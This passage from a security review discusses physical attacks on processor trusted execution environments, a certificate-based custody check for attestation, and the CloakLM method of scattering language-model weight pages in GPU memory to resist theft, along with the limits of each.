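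Intel (2025) replied that its earlier position had not changed and that it does not promise its technology will stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same view. This is consistent with their documentation, which relies on data centres to guard the hardware. But some services, especially in the blockchain industry, let anyone add a computer to their network if it passes attestation. A stranger can run the attack at home and then join such a network.

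No update can fix the flaw in existing chips. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption through microcode, the low-level instructions that a processor maker can update. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption on every write and so resisted these attacks, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel has discontinued it.

Customers can instead check who has custody of the machine. Sakurai (2026) proposes in *TEE Anchor* that a trusted organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. A customer then compares the identifier in the attestation report with the one in the certificate. A report from the attacker's own machine fails this comparison, even if the attacker has stolen that machine's signing key. In a prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

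This helps against someone who runs an unauthorised machine elsewhere and pretends it belongs to a reputable cloud, but not against a cloud employee who inserts the device, a case Sakurai excludes. The customer therefore has to trust the operator's physical security again, though not its software or its remote administrators.

### Hiding the weights by rearranging them

A physical attacker might also target the weights in the GPU's memory, where even confidential computing leaves them unencrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) propose *CloakLM* to make a stolen copy of that memory hard to use. Serving software usually stores a model's layers in order, in long unbroken stretches, so a thief who copies the memory can rebuild the model. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the 2-megabyte pages that hold them. The GPU's page tables record where each page went, so the model runs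 normally. CloakLM also fills the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

On an unprotected server, the researchers used a copy of the GPU's memory to rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours, trying different page orders until the model gave a known correct answer. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. That amount fills 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. The meaningless traffic also raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

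The speed of answers did not measurably change. Loading took 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. The researchers assumed that the link to the GPU is mostly idle during inference. A service that constantly moves KV caches between main memory and the GPU would have less spare bandwidth for the extra traffic.

Unlike confidential computing, CloakLM trusts the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers, and defends against someone who reads the memory or the link from outside that software. An intruder who has taken over the host, or who can read the page tables, can put the pages back in order. The two methods could be useful together, since confidential computing blocks the host and CloakLM would scramble whatever a thief read from the GPU by physical means.

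Jain and colleagues would count their defence a success if rebuilding a stolen model cost more than training one, but their tests do not show this. Eight hours of failed attempts is far less effort than training a large model, and the attack tried orderings of the whole copy. An attacker who could tell from the numbers in two pages that they belong together could rebuild the model piece by piece, with far fewer guesses. The test of spying on the link was a simulation, and its target was a small image classifier, not a language model.
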